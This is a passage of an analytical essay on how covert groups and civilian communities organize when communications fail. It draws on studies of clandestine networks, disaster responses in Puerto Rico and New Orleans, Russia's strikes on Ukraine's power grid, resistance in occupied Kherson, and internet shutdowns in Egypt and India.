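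Computation is therefore unlikely to stop a real leader, but all of these methods require a complete map of who knows whom, and compartmentation is meant to ensure that nobody has one. Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, point out that it is also hard to arrange for a network to have no center, because whoever arranges this becomes the center.

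### Smugglers, hijackers and suffragettes

Morselli and colleagues (2007) compared a Canadian drug-trafficking network with a map of the September 11 hijackers and their associates, which Valdis Krebs had drawn from public reports. The hijackers' network was stretched out, with few links and no clear center, while the traffickers' network had a busy core. Morselli and colleagues argue that traffickers accept the extra exposure because they want quick financial returns, while people with a political cause can wait.

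Crossley and colleagues doubt that the difference is so clear, because political movements also need money and often have to act quickly. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, similarly question whether drug networks are uniformly driven by profit. The evidence on the political side was also thin. Crossley and colleagues found that almost everyone who claimed real-world support for the trade-off relied on Krebs's map, which covers one operation by one organization.

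A fixed map also misses changes over time. Smith, Senne and colleagues (2013), in *Network Detection Theory and Performance*, note that the hijackers held meetings that briefly connected distant parts of the network, then stopped using those links. Other groups have changed in the opposite direction from the models. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a study which found that the cells behind attacks in Madrid and at five places in Southeast Asia all became denser as the attack approached. One explanation is that people who feel safe put their effort into the attack rather than into rearranging who knows whom.

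The British suffragettes, who broke the law to win votes for women, can be compared before and after their movement went underground. In the early years they wanted to be arrested, because trials brought publicity. In 1913 and 1914 many turned to arson and bombs, which carried longer sentences, and tried not to get caught. A new law also let the authorities release hunger strikers and rearrest them once they had recovered, which gave some women a chance to disappear. One swapped clothes with a male visitor, took his wife's arm and walked past the policeman outside to a meeting.

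Crossley and colleagues used a Home Office file that lists 1,214 people and 1,992 court appearances between 1906 and 1914. They counted two people as linked if they had appeared in court together, which meant the police had arrested them in the same action. The average defendant had between 40 and 92 links in the four earlier phases of the campaign, but 9 in the last phase, 1913 and 1914. The largest connected group fell from more than 90 percent of defendants to 52 percent, and the links became less concentrated on a few people. Among the 75 people who were in court both before and during the last phase, the average fell from about 10 links to 3.

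The trade-off predicts this, but secrecy may not be the only reason. The change of tactics would have reduced the number of links anyway, because a hundred women can march on Parliament and be arrested together, while burning down an empty house takes two or three. The file also leaves out women who escaped and those who gave orders or ran safe houses. The movement's main organization was in crisis after expelling several leading figures, and nothing suggests that anyone deliberately designed cells. By the end, small groups seem to have been acting independently. Such groups can't betray each other, but they can coordinate only through something public, such as a well-known date or a kind of target everybody recognizes.

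### Friends and relatives

Most of the models assume a designer can give a network any shape, but real groups start with people who already know each other. The sociologist Bonnie Erickson argued in 1981 that secret societies recruit mainly through existing relationships, because members need to trust one another before they take risks together. A secret organization then takes the shape of the families and friendships it grew out of, which tend to be dense.

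Drawing on histories of the IRA, Crossley and colleagues report that its South Armagh brigade, one of the most effective and hardest to penetrate, refused to adopt cells. Elsewhere, members of different cells belonged to the same families and neighborhoods, where enough people knew what was going on to make membership an open secret. Cells in Britain were an exception because distance kept them apart.

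The reorganization did have some effect. Gill, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal Connections*, studied links between IRA members from 1970 to 1998 and found that these links changed in line with the formal structure. Members were also more likely to be linked if they did the same kind of work. But members still know their relatives after a reorganization changes whom they work with.

A group would not necessarily be better off without these ties, because neighbors who know too much about it also provide beds, money and recruits. Duhart, who studied the IRA and the Basque group ETA, describes how armed groups cut off from recruits and resources rebuilt their connections through allied organizations that worked openly.

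The suffragettes fit Erickson's argument less well. If secrecy had made them fall back on old comrades, the last phase should have brought fewer newcomers and fewer new partnerships. But 77 percent of those tried in 1913 and 1914 were in court for the first time, slightly more than in the two earlier phases. Among the experienced defendants, 86 percent of links were with people they had not been in court with before, a share no lower than in the earlier phases. The court file can't show whether some of these new partners were old friends who had never been arrested together.

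Strict compartmentation can work for a time, even in a crowded city. During the Algerian war of independence, the National Liberation Front (FLN) divided its military network in Algiers into separate branches that communicated only with the chief, Yacef Saadi. Smith and colleagues cite an account that he ran it for several months from within 200 yards of the French commandant's office. The structure was close to a star network, so it depended heavily on Saadi. French paratroopers, who tortured prisoners for names, captured him in September 1957, and the network collapsed within weeks.

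The Prosper network in wartime France had much less separation. British-trained agents built it up around Paris from the autumn of 1942. It grew quickly, its leading members met often, and it had contacts with several other networks. In June 1943 the Germans arrested its leader, Francis Suttill, along with his courier and his radio operator. They used the operator's radio to try to deceive London. Hundreds of arrests followed across northern France. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to treachery, captured papers or prisoners who talked, so it is unclear how much better a stricter structure would have done.

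Almost all of these maps come from groups that the police at least partly caught, which could bias them in either direction. Dense groups may be overrepresented because one arrest leads to many others, but a group can also look sparse because investigators never found the rest of it. *Come at the king, you best not miss* partly avoids the problem, because the police arrested a key member of a drug network mid-investigation and monitored the others for another year. The remaining members became more careful and lost some efficiency, but they kept working together and still talked on phones that the police had tapped.

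## Field studies of disasters and civilian blackouts

Hurricanes, earthquakes and power failures can cut off a whole population, but nobody hunts the people who organize a response. Secret organizations face that danger even when the telephones work, because the police can still break them up. Researchers can interview disaster organizers openly a few weeks later, so the evidence is much better than for most undergrounds.

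### The first hours

*Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) recounts how US government agencies funded disaster research in the late 1940s and early 1950s to learn whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack. The sociologists found very little panic. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993), which draws on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center, reports that people are frightened in disasters but rarely flee wildly or break down. Panic requires a sudden threat in a small space, an escape route that still seems open, and nobody nearby who can help. This combination is unusual, and it is more likely in a nightclub fire than in a flooded city.

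Survivors usually start searching for others before the disaster is over, and Quarantelli estimates that they carry out more than 90 percent of rescues. They look to relatives and friends for food and shelter and turn to official relief organizations almost last.

Dynes and his colleagues classified disaster-response groups by whether their tasks and structure are old or new. Firefighters putting out fires have an old task and an old structure. A church that turns its hall into a kitchen keeps its structure but takes on a new task, while a Red Cross chapter may do its usual work with a new structure that includes hundreds of unfamiliar volunteers. An emergent group is new in both respects. Its members may never have worked together, and none has done the job before.

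*Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969) compares three emergencies in which new groups formed with two in which none did, and considers whether people's state of mind, their culture and the structure of the community explain the difference. In general, people start a group when they see an urgent need that no existing organization is meeting.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded most of New Orleans in 2005, led to several field studies. *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli, 2006) examines how people there improvised. According to JoHo's student summary, *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe by Rodriguez et al. (2006)*, one group of friends got their families to safety and then stayed to rescue neighbors by boat. They called themselves the Robin Hood Looters because they took food from abandoned houses. They agreed to carry no weapons and to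 pick up only survivors, not bodies. Another group moved into a school with canned food, batteries and a radio, expelled people who were vandalizing it, and helped elderly neighbors to the roof for helicopters to pick up.

These groups could see or ask what was needed because the people they were helping lived nearby. Larger organizations find this harder. Quarantelli argues that they seldom run out of ways to communicate, since runners and amateur radio quickly replace broken telephones, but that information often reaches the wrong person, such as the head nurse in an emergency room, and goes no further. Officials also work until they collapse, and their replacements lack their knowledge because nobody wrote it down. A clandestine group avoids written records, so it would probably lose even more when a leader drops out.

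Quarantelli says that most communication channels survive in all but the most catastrophic disasters, but those are the disasters that most resemble a deliberate attack on a country's infrastructure.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, on September 20, 2017. The next morning, 1,703 of its 1,789 cell sites were out of service, and 48 of its 78 counties had no working sites, according to Converge Digest's *FCC* (2017), citing the US communications regulator. A month later, 70 percent of sites were still down. But the phone companies had agreed to let customers use each other's networks, and Converge Digest reports that the remaining sites covered about 61 percent of the population. A count of broken towers can therefore overstate the loss of service for callers. By mid-January, 9.2 percent of sites were out, according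 to the FCC (2018).

Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. On average, the households went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without cell service. The true averages are higher, because the count stopped on December 31. In the most remote areas, 83 percent of households had no electricity for the whole period.

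Even so, in the first week families found isolated places where a phone could still get a signal. Emery, Niles and colleagues (2021), in *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans*, report that news of these places spread quickly in person and by battery-operated radio, until dozens of cars were parked at the roadside with passengers holding phones in the air. Under an occupation, the police would find these places just as easily.

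Casa Pueblo, a community organization in the mountain town of Adjuntas, already had its own solar panels, and neighbors came to charge phones and run medical equipment. In the city of Caguas, activists started a kitchen that grew into a mutual aid center, and other towns copied it.

Residents may distrust the people who hand out scarce supplies after a disaster. In *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*, which draws on interviews in ten communities, one person remembers taking small amounts of water from house to house because the mayor had little to share among more than 50,000 people. Some residents, who had no easy way to check how much water had arrived, thought the helpers were hiding the rest.

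The official death toll from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64 for months. The government later accepted an estimate of 2,975. Kishore and colleagues used a household survey to estimate 4,645 excess deaths by the end of the year, with a very wide range, 793 to 8,498. Wind and water directly caused few of the deaths. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, interviewed relatives of people who died in the first two weeks and found that only about a tenth of those deaths occurred on the day of the storm. The most common causes were conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease. In the household survey, relatives blamed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane on delayed or interrupted medical care.

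*Hurricane Maria's Impacts on Puerto Rico* (Main and Dillard, 2025) estimates that landslides and fallen trees initially left 51 percent of people with no road to a hospital, and that 12 percent still had none a month later. But more than half of the people who died in the first two weeks had been admitted to a hospital, and many hospitals had failing generators, stopped elevators or leaking ceilings.

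Kishore and colleagues found no large or significant link between remoteness and the death rate after Hurricane Maria, although remote places waited longest for power and phones. With only 38 deaths after the storm in their sample, they could easily have missed a moderate link. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) used death certificates to map deaths from chronic disease. The neighborhoods at high risk after the storm tended to have more old people, more apartment buildings and more households without a car. Someone on the eighth floor of a building with no working elevator may be as cut off as a farmer in the mountains, even with hundreds of neighbors.

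In July 2019, hundreds of thousands of Puerto Ricans protested against their government for two weeks, and the governor resigned. Anger over the hurricane contributed, along with corruption arrests and leaked messages between the governor and his aides. Phones and electricity were working again by then, but the delay after the hurricane may have had more to do with the timing of the scandals than with communications.

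### Shorter blackouts and a prediction of collapse

The blackout of April 28, 2025, affected far more people for much less time. Shortly after 12:30 p.m. Spanish time, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Portugal had power again shortly after midnight, and Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 4 a.m. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to a cascade of excessive voltages. The Spanish government's review found no evidence of a cyberattack.

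Cell sites ran on batteries for a while and then failed. Cloudflare, an internet company, reported that within five hours internet traffic was about 90 percent below the previous week's level in Portugal and 80 percent below in Spain. People bought battery radios or gathered around parked cars to listen, and passers-by directed traffic at dark intersections. Rescuers freed about 35,000 passengers from stranded trains. In Galicia, fumes from a generator killed three members of one family.

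People gathered around a car radio heard the news together, as villagers had heard the soap opera over the loudspeaker. But the listeners couldn't reply, and whoever controls the transmitters decides what everyone hears.

On January 3, 2026, arsonists burned cables on a bridge over the Teltow Canal in Berlin and cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in the southwest of the city. A letter claiming responsibility carried the name of a far-left group. The last customers got their power back on January 7, after more than four days of freezing weather. The city opened emergency shelters, and people elsewhere in Berlin offered beds. Residents could walk or take a bus to a district with heating and working phones, so we can learn little from this attack about losing power across a whole country.

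The best-known study of a long blackout is a 2011 report by the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment. It examined how each sector would be affected if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. Most phones would fail within hours, and filling stations couldn't pump fuel, which would stop the trucks that supply food and the generators that keep hospitals open. The report concludes that after a few days, the authorities could no longer supply the population with essential goods, and a collapse of society as a whole could hardly be prevented.

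The engineering in that report is convincing, and much of what happened to Puerto Rico's hospitals fits it. The report's argument that society would collapse once supplies failed is weaker, because there was no comparable modern blackout to study when it was written. Puerto Rico's blackout lasted much longer than two weeks without society collapsing, but the island is smaller and warmer than Germany, and a rich country sent it food, fuel and generators. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* notes that some dialysis centers had to bring generators and water filters from the mainland. An opponent could block such deliveries, and neighbors who cooperate still can't make their own insulin or diesel.

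### Why some neighborhoods do better

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich studies why neighborhoods with similar damage recover differently and attributes much of the difference to social ties. He distinguishes bonding ties among people who are alike, bridging ties between groups, and linking ties to people in power. *Building Resilience* (2012) examines the Tokyo earthquake of 1923, the Kobe earthquake of 1995, the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and Hurricane Katrina.

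In Kobe, residents of Mano, a neighborhood with a long history of local activism, formed bucket brigades and put out fires, while people in nearby Mikura watched their homes burn. Aldrich couldn't count social ties directly across whole cities, so he used voter turnout and the number of political demonstrations in each police precinct for Tokyo, and the number of new nonprofit organizations per person for Kobe. In both cities, these measures predicted the return of population better than the amount of damage did.

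Population growth over several years is a poor measure of how well people organized in the first week, and people may also vote more where they trust the government. Aldrich and Yasuyuki Sawada later studied deaths from the 2011 tsunami in Japan instead. Coastal towns with less crime, which they took as a sign of trust, lost a smaller share of their people, even after allowing for the height of the wave. One explanation is that neighbors helped the old and sick to higher ground in the half hour or so before the water came.

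The Tokyo result is the most relevant to resistance because it suggests that people who had organized protests were also better at organizing a recovery. But strong ties can also do harm. In 1923, vigilante groups in and around Tokyo murdered thousands of Koreans after false rumors spread about them. In southern India, village councils that distributed aid efficiently often left out widows and members of the lowest castes. An occupation would change linking ties the most, since the official who used to bring help might now report to the enemy.

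### Looting, and residents treated as enemies

After the power failed in New York City on the night of July 13, 1977, people looted or damaged more than 1,600 stores, over 1,000 fires broke out, and police arrested about 3,800 people. A 1965 blackout had led to almost no looting, but it began on a cool November evening when shopkeepers were still at work. The 1977 blackout came on a hot night when most stores had closed, and unemployment in the city was high. Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter, in *Blackout Looting!* (1979), found that experienced criminals started the looting and others joined in later, much as in Granovetter's model of a riot. Nobody had to tell people when to start, because everyone could see that the lights were out and the police were overwhelmed. A blackout can act as a signal for collective action, though looters, unlike an organized resistance, don't have to agree on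 a target or keep a secret.

Natural disasters have also led to mass looting, but very rarely. Tierney and colleagues describe open looting on St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Quarantelli investigated why this happened there and not in other places the storm had hit hard. The hurricane had destroyed most buildings and left the government helpless, and nobody knew when help would come. The island also had high crime and sharp divisions of class and race. A hostile power could easily create the same destruction, government helplessness and uncertainty about help.

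In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an SSRC essay, Quarantelli accepts that there was looting in New Orleans after Katrina but considers helpful behavior far more common. He also mentions anecdotal accounts that only about two-thirds of the police reported for duty and stayed. Writing a few months after the storm, Tierney and colleagues say that nobody had solid data on how much looting took place, and that many of the worst stories, including multiple murders in the Superdome, were false. The stories still influenced officials, who within three days of the storm ordered police to turn from rescuing people to pursuing looters.

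The authorities then began treating residents somewhat as an occupier might. Soldiers with assault rifles patrolled under a curfew, searched evacuees for weapons and broke down doors to look for survivors. Sheriff's deputies had orders to handcuff people who refused to leave their homes. But the authorities also delivered food and evacuated the sick, and the Robin Hood Looters handed survivors over to the police and National Guard, who gave the group ready-made meals in return.

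Quarantelli's essay is mainly about what he calls consensus situations, in which nobody intends the harm, and he distinguishes these from riots and terrorist attacks. A group in a consensus situation benefits from being easy to find because volunteers, supplies and people in need can all come to it. The school in New Orleans at first admitted anyone who turned up, but a resistance group that did so would sooner or later admit an informer.

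## Surveys and reports from Ukraine under attacks on its power grid

Since October 2022, Russia has deliberately caused blackouts in Ukraine, and it can attack again as soon as crews repair the damage. Most of the country is not occupied, so people there can still organize openly, much as disaster survivors do. People in the southern city of Kherson could not organize openly during the eight months Russia held it in 2022.

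### Five winters of strikes

Hackers, whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. Russia's missile campaign against the grid began on October 10, 2022. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) describes how Russia spent much of the first winter hitting high-voltage substations, which carry electricity from power plants to cities.

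In 2024, Russia shifted its attacks to power plants, which are slower and more expensive to restore, according to *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025). UN monitors recorded nine waves of attacks between March and August. According to Global Rift, the monitors put the loss at about nine gigawatts, or about half of what Ukraine needs in winter. By June, 73 percent of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation.

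The strikes of winter 2025–26 also cut off heating. Many Ukrainian apartment buildings get hot water for their radiators from central plants that also generate electricity, so one missile can cut off both. Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* counts 12 major attacks between December and March, and by the end of the winter Ukraine was short 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. In Troieshchyna, a Kyiv district of nearly 300,000 people, the radiators stayed cold for a month while temperatures fell to minus 15 degrees Celsius. But by the second week of March, Kyiv had no outages.

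The recovery did not last. Ukraine's energy ministry has counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector since September 2026, according to *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (ABC News, 2026), and by late November most regions had scheduled power cuts. Substations are again a main target. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that on November 3 Russia launched its biggest attack of the year on energy facilities and stopped three power plants. Nuclear plants produce more than half of Ukraine's electricity, and Russia can cut off much of that supply by destroying enough substations, without hitting a reactor. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) adds that repeat strikes now damage equipment before crews can finish repairing it.

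### What Ukrainians tell pollsters

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) interviewed 1,003 people from January 23 to 29, 2026, during the winter cold, by calling random mobile numbers in government-controlled territory. *Ukrainian resilience remains strong as war enters fifth year* (Nynko, 2026) reports that 88 percent thought Russia was attacking the energy system to force Ukraine to surrender. When KIIS asked how much longer they were ready to endure the war, 65 percent said as long as necessary. According to Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable*, the share was 72 percent in Kyiv, where the energy crisis was severe.

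KIIS has asked the second question many times, and the answers have changed a good deal.

| KIIS survey | People interviewed | Ready to endure as long as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | not given | 62% |
| January 23–29, 2026 | 1,003 | 65% |
| March 1–8, 2026 | 1,003 | 54% |
| April 2026 | 1,005 | 48% |
| July 20–August 3, 2026 | 974 | 61% |
| October 16–25, 2026 | 828 | 63% |
| November 21–December 2, 2026 | 1,026 | 55% |

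Re: Russia notes that even January's 65 percent was lower than in 2022 to 2024. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about six points between two polls could be due to chance, so the small rise in January may mean nothing. The fall that followed is real, and UNN's *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (2026) dates its start to between late January and mid-February. The latest drop is probably real too. Grushetskyi's *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (2026) attributes it mainly to an increase in undecided people, to 18 percent from 11 to 13 percent in October. Grushetskyi, who directs KIIS, suggests the strikes, the cold and the political situation as possible causes.

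Blackouts alone can't explain these changes, because the low point in April came after Kyiv had its electricity back. The Rating Group, another Ukrainian pollster, found that 51 percent of people felt emotionally exhausted in February 2026, slightly more than the 47 percent at the start of the invasion. By April the figure had dropped to 39 percent (Markova, 2026, *Winter without electricity exhausted Ukrainians more than start of full-scale war*). So people were recovering from the winter while their willingness to endure the war stayed low or fell further.

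The wording of the question affects the results as much as the date does. In an academic survey of 1,033 people in April 2026, which PONARS Eurasia published, 58 percent said they could endure war-related hardship for as long as it takes. KIIS asked about enduring the war that same month, and its figure was ten points lower.

The differences are larger when pollsters ask what Ukraine should do. In October 2022, two weeks into the missile campaign, 86 percent told KIIS that Ukraine should keep fighting even if the strikes on its cities continued, according to Reuters' *Most Ukrainians back continued armed resistance to Russia* (2022). In 2026, KIIS asked 828 people what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave them without electricity, heat and sewage in winter. Grushetskyi's *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries* (2026) reports that 76 percent chose to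 continue armed resistance. But in Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026), only 24 percent favored fighting until victory, down from 73 percent in 2022, while 66 percent wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. The 2026 KIIS question offered complying with Russia's demands as the alternative to resistance, and many people who want negotiations would refuse to comply.

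Most people have also stayed where they are. Gradus' *Majority of Ukrainians stay home despite blackouts* (2026) reports that the attacks on the energy system had not made 87 percent of 1,000 respondents move. Gradus surveyed them through a phone app on January 22, 2026, and included only people aged 18 to 60 in cities of more than 50,000. KIIS also interviewed older people and villagers that month. Its *More than half of Ukrainians oppose giving up territory* (2026) reports that fewer than 3 percent had moved elsewhere and fewer than 7 percent had left and come back. Some of those who stayed may have had nowhere to go. Culverwell reports that many residents were leaving Kyiv this November ahead of the winter.

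Some respondents probably give the answer that sounds patriotic. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) describes a test in which KIIS asked people about an acquaintance's opinion instead of their own, and trust in the president fell from 61 to 53 percent. The same method made no difference to answers about giving up territory, according to Re: Russia, so this distortion is probably modest. A bigger problem is that the polls leave out people under occupation and refugees abroad, and OSW adds that they also miss front-line soldiers and people who live close to the fighting. A telephone poll will also tend to miss people whose phones have no charge or signal, and their answers would be the most useful here.

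PONARS Eurasia comes closer to measuring people's ability to organize, which is different from their willingness to endure a war. Among people sure that their neighbors would help with a serious problem, 69 percent were ready to endure hardship indefinitely, compared with 48 percent of those who said they could not count on local support. Helpful neighbors may strengthen people's resolve, or people who are already determined may think better of their neighbors.

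### How the power and phones come back

For REACH's *The consequences of power outages, and factors contributing to social resilience* (2025), researchers spoke to about 70 officials, aid workers and residents. The loss of water and phone service stood out in their answers. In late 2022, several districts of Kharkiv had no communications, and one resident had to drive to the fire station to report an apartment fire.

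Grid operators first ration the remaining power, so that hospitals and pumps keep running while homes get power in turns. Crews then start repairs, often with parts from other plants. DTEK, the largest private energy company, had up to 4,000 people on this work after last winter, and companies search Europe for spare transformers and turbines. Since spring 2022, Ukraine has also been able to import electricity through a connection to the European grid. More than 40 percent of these imports come from Hungary, even though its government opposed Ukraine on other matters. Jermalavičius and colleagues note that the system had plenty of spare capacity before the war. They advise energy companies to keep their skilled workers out of the army.

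Local equipment replaces some of the lost power and communications. Generators keep phone masts running, and satellite terminals, mostly from the American company Starlink, connect places where cables and masts have failed. The authorities also open "Points of Invincibility," heated tents and public rooms where people can charge phones, get online and have a hot drink. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reports that these were all over Kyiv in January, when more than a million people in the city had no electricity. Soloviova's *Surviving the winter* describes smaller local energy hubs, such as solar panels that run an apartment building's elevators and heating equipment, or keep a hospital's intensive care unit working. According to Kyiv Post, Ukrainians connected more than 5,000 small or renewable power facilities to the grid in 2025, twice as many as the year before.

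Several European governments have since drawn on these measures in their own defense plans, but nearly all of the measures require a working state and friendly countries. Ukraine depends on foreigners for its satellite links. In October 2026, KIIS asked what the country should do if the United States threatened to limit Starlink and other help unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian oil refineries. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the strikes to continue.

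REACH also interviewed nine people in villages near the eastern town of Lyman, which have had no grid electricity since 2022 and no mobile service. Their situation is much closer to a lasting loss than anything in Kyiv. Residents pump water by hand and run generators for short periods. One resident watches the news on television but soon switches it off to save fuel. The regional military administration had supplied some of the generators, so even these villages had help from the state.

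### Kherson under occupation

Russian troops captured Kherson in early March 2022. For several weeks, residents protested in Freedom Square with Ukrainian flags. Soldiers broke up the crowds with tear gas, stun grenades and gunfire, and the large protests ended in late April.

On April 30, internet and mobile service failed across the region. When the internet came back, a local provider's traffic ran through Miranda Media, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and from there into Russia's national network. Engineers abroad could see this because internet providers announce to one another which routes lead to their customers. Ukrainian technicians restored the old route within days, but the Russians rerouted the traffic again at the end of May. Ukrainian mobile networks stopped working at about the same time, and shops began selling unbranded Russian SIM cards to people who showed a passport.

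The occupiers then controlled Kherson's network. They blocked Facebook, Instagram and other sites, and Russian law gives the security services access to providers' traffic. Many residents used VPNs, which encrypt a connection and route it through a computer elsewhere. A VPN hides what someone reads or sends, but the provider can often detect it, and it doesn't protect messages already on the person's phone.

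People nevertheless kept reporting the positions of Russian troops and vehicles. Some wrote to relatives or soldiers they knew, then deleted the conversation. Others used eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a Ukrainian government chatbot that kept out false reports from the Russians by checking users' identities through the state's official app. The check required an identity system that Ukraine had built before the war and a connection to servers outside Russian control.

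Informers of this kind don't need to coordinate, since each can report separately to the army. The Yellow Ribbon movement, which began in Kherson that April, needed only a little more coordination. It used the messaging app Telegram to ask people to tie yellow ribbons in public places, put up leaflets and paint the letter Ї, which exists in Ukrainian but not Russian. Participants didn't have to meet or know one another's names. Each ribbon was a sign that somebody nearby still opposed the occupation.

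Some resisters used lethal violence. In June 2022, a car bomb killed Dmytro Savluchenko, an official in the occupation administration. Ukraine's military and intelligence services supported sabotage behind Russian lines, so outsiders can't tell how much of it residents organized on their own.

The Russians arrested veterans, former police officers, journalists, activists and local officials, including the city's mayor. They worked from lists of names and relied on informers. Soldiers searched phones at checkpoints and in people's homes, looking for photographs, contacts and pro-Ukrainian channels. Many prisoners later described beatings and electric shocks during interrogations about other resisters. Most of these methods would have worked without control of the internet, though nobody outside the Russian security services knows how many arrests began with intercepted traffic.

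Most of what we know about the resistance in Kherson comes from people who survived and spoke after the Russians had left, and the Ukrainian government has reasons to make the resistance look larger than it was. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because Ukrainian forces were close enough to strike a target soon after someone reported it, and residents could reasonably hope the army would return.

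Before withdrawing from Kherson in November, Russian forces destroyed much of the equipment that supplied the city with electricity, water and mobile service. When Ukrainian soldiers entered on November 11, the city had no power or working phones. Crowds gathered in Freedom Square with flags they had kept hidden for months, and no Russian soldiers were left to stop them. Over the next few days, people stood around Starlink terminals in the square to call their relatives.

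## Statistical studies of internet shutdowns, and Iran in 2026

The Russian occupiers of Kherson first cut the city's internet and later restored it under their own control. Governments facing protests at home can do the same, and they have cut networks often enough for researchers to compare cases. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, reports 1,118 shutdowns in 77 countries since 2016. Totals depend on the date and the definition of a shutdown. Bruce Schneier and Zach Rosson, whose article Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes, reported more than 240 for 2025 by December, well below Access Now's later count. They note that a government can easily cut off a country that has only one mobile provider or two cables to the outside world.

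### Egypt, January 28, 2011

Protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on January 25, 2011. Just after midnight on January 28, the government shut down almost every internet provider but left one that served the stock exchange running. Mobile phones stopped working in most cities that morning. Far more people protested that day than before. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 people in Cairo's Tahrir Square on January 25 and more than 200,000 in the center of the city on January 28. By 6 p.m. that day, the police had lost control and the government had called in the army. Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

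The political scientist Navid Hassanpour thinks the shutdown itself helped the protests spread. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour 2017) uses organizers' emails and a minute-by-minute account of January 25 to compare that day with January 28, when protests broke out all over Cairo instead of staying around Tahrir Square. An earlier version of the paper, outlined by the blogger Slee, counts eight separate protest sites. It suggests that the shutdown angered people who had stayed out of politics, forced them to talk face to face, and left each neighborhood to organize its own protest.

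Hassanpour's model is a variant of Granovetter's, in which each person joins once enough others have. Suppose a woman will protest when a quarter of the people she is in touch with are protesting. She follows twenty people by phone and online, and four of them are protesting, so she stays home. After a shutdown, she knows only what her four closest neighbors are doing, and she will go out if one of them has. Because her threshold is a share of her contacts, losing touch with inactive friends can make her more likely to act. It can also make her less likely to act, if her four active friends live across town and none of her neighbors is protesting. In the earlier example of the square, thresholds were numbers of people, so those who could see only half the rioters stopped joining.

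The main objection is that January 28 was a Friday. Organizers had already called for a "Friday of Anger," and hundreds of thousands of men would be at midday prayers in mosques across Cairo and could march from there. The Muslim Brotherhood, the largest opposition group, also backed the protests that day, which it had not officially done on the 25th. Both factors would have made the protests larger and more scattered even if the phones had worked. The government had also blocked Facebook and Twitter for several hours on January 25, and according to Gerbaudo, some activists had prepared by collecting each other's email addresses and posting meeting points well in advance.

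Gerbaudo nevertheless agrees with Hassanpour that the cut backfired. He interviewed 15 middle-class activists in the summer of 2011 and concludes that the cut turned young internet users against Mubarak and sent people into the streets because they could no longer follow events from home. But by interviewing only activists, he would have missed people who stayed home because they couldn't reach their friends. The crowds kept growing after the internet came back on February 2, so large protests did not depend on the cut. Landlines and satellite television worked throughout the cut.

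### Larger studies

One day in one city isn't enough to determine whether shutdowns increase protest. Comparing many shutdowns is also difficult, because governments usually cut a network when protest is already growing or when they expect trouble. A change in the size of protests the next day might have happened without the shutdown, since they might have been growing anyway or already have peaked. Places with shutdowns also differ beforehand from places without them. In India, for example, Miner finds that shutdowns fit a pattern of targeting political opponents, though officials often present them as impartial safety measures.

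India has had more shutdowns than any other country, and because most are local, researchers have many cases to compare. *A cork or a faucet?* (Belenkov and Sedashov, 2025) uses district data from 2016 to 2022 to test whether a shutdown predicts the number of protests in the same district the next day. In the models with statistically significant results, shutdowns led to more protests. Belenkov and Sedashov had no attendance data, however, and warn that a shutdown might produce many small protests with fewer people overall. A government worried about a crowd storming the parliament would consider that a success.

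Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) also studied India and found that shutdowns were associated with much larger increases in violent protest than in peaceful protest. He argues that this is because violence requires less coordination. People can throw stones at the nearest police station without a plan, whereas a peaceful march needs a route, a time and some discipline. But officials may also be quicker to cut the network when they expect a riot.

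In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) plotted daily counts of demonstrations and riots before, during and after internet or social media disruptions in African countries between January 2017 and early May 2019. They saw no strong, clear effect in either direction, and they do not claim a statistical link. Where protest had been going on for some time, it usually continued as before or increased after the disruption. In Ethiopia, the number of peaceful demonstrations was highest on November 29, 2017, before the social media shutdown, and on December 19, in the middle of it.

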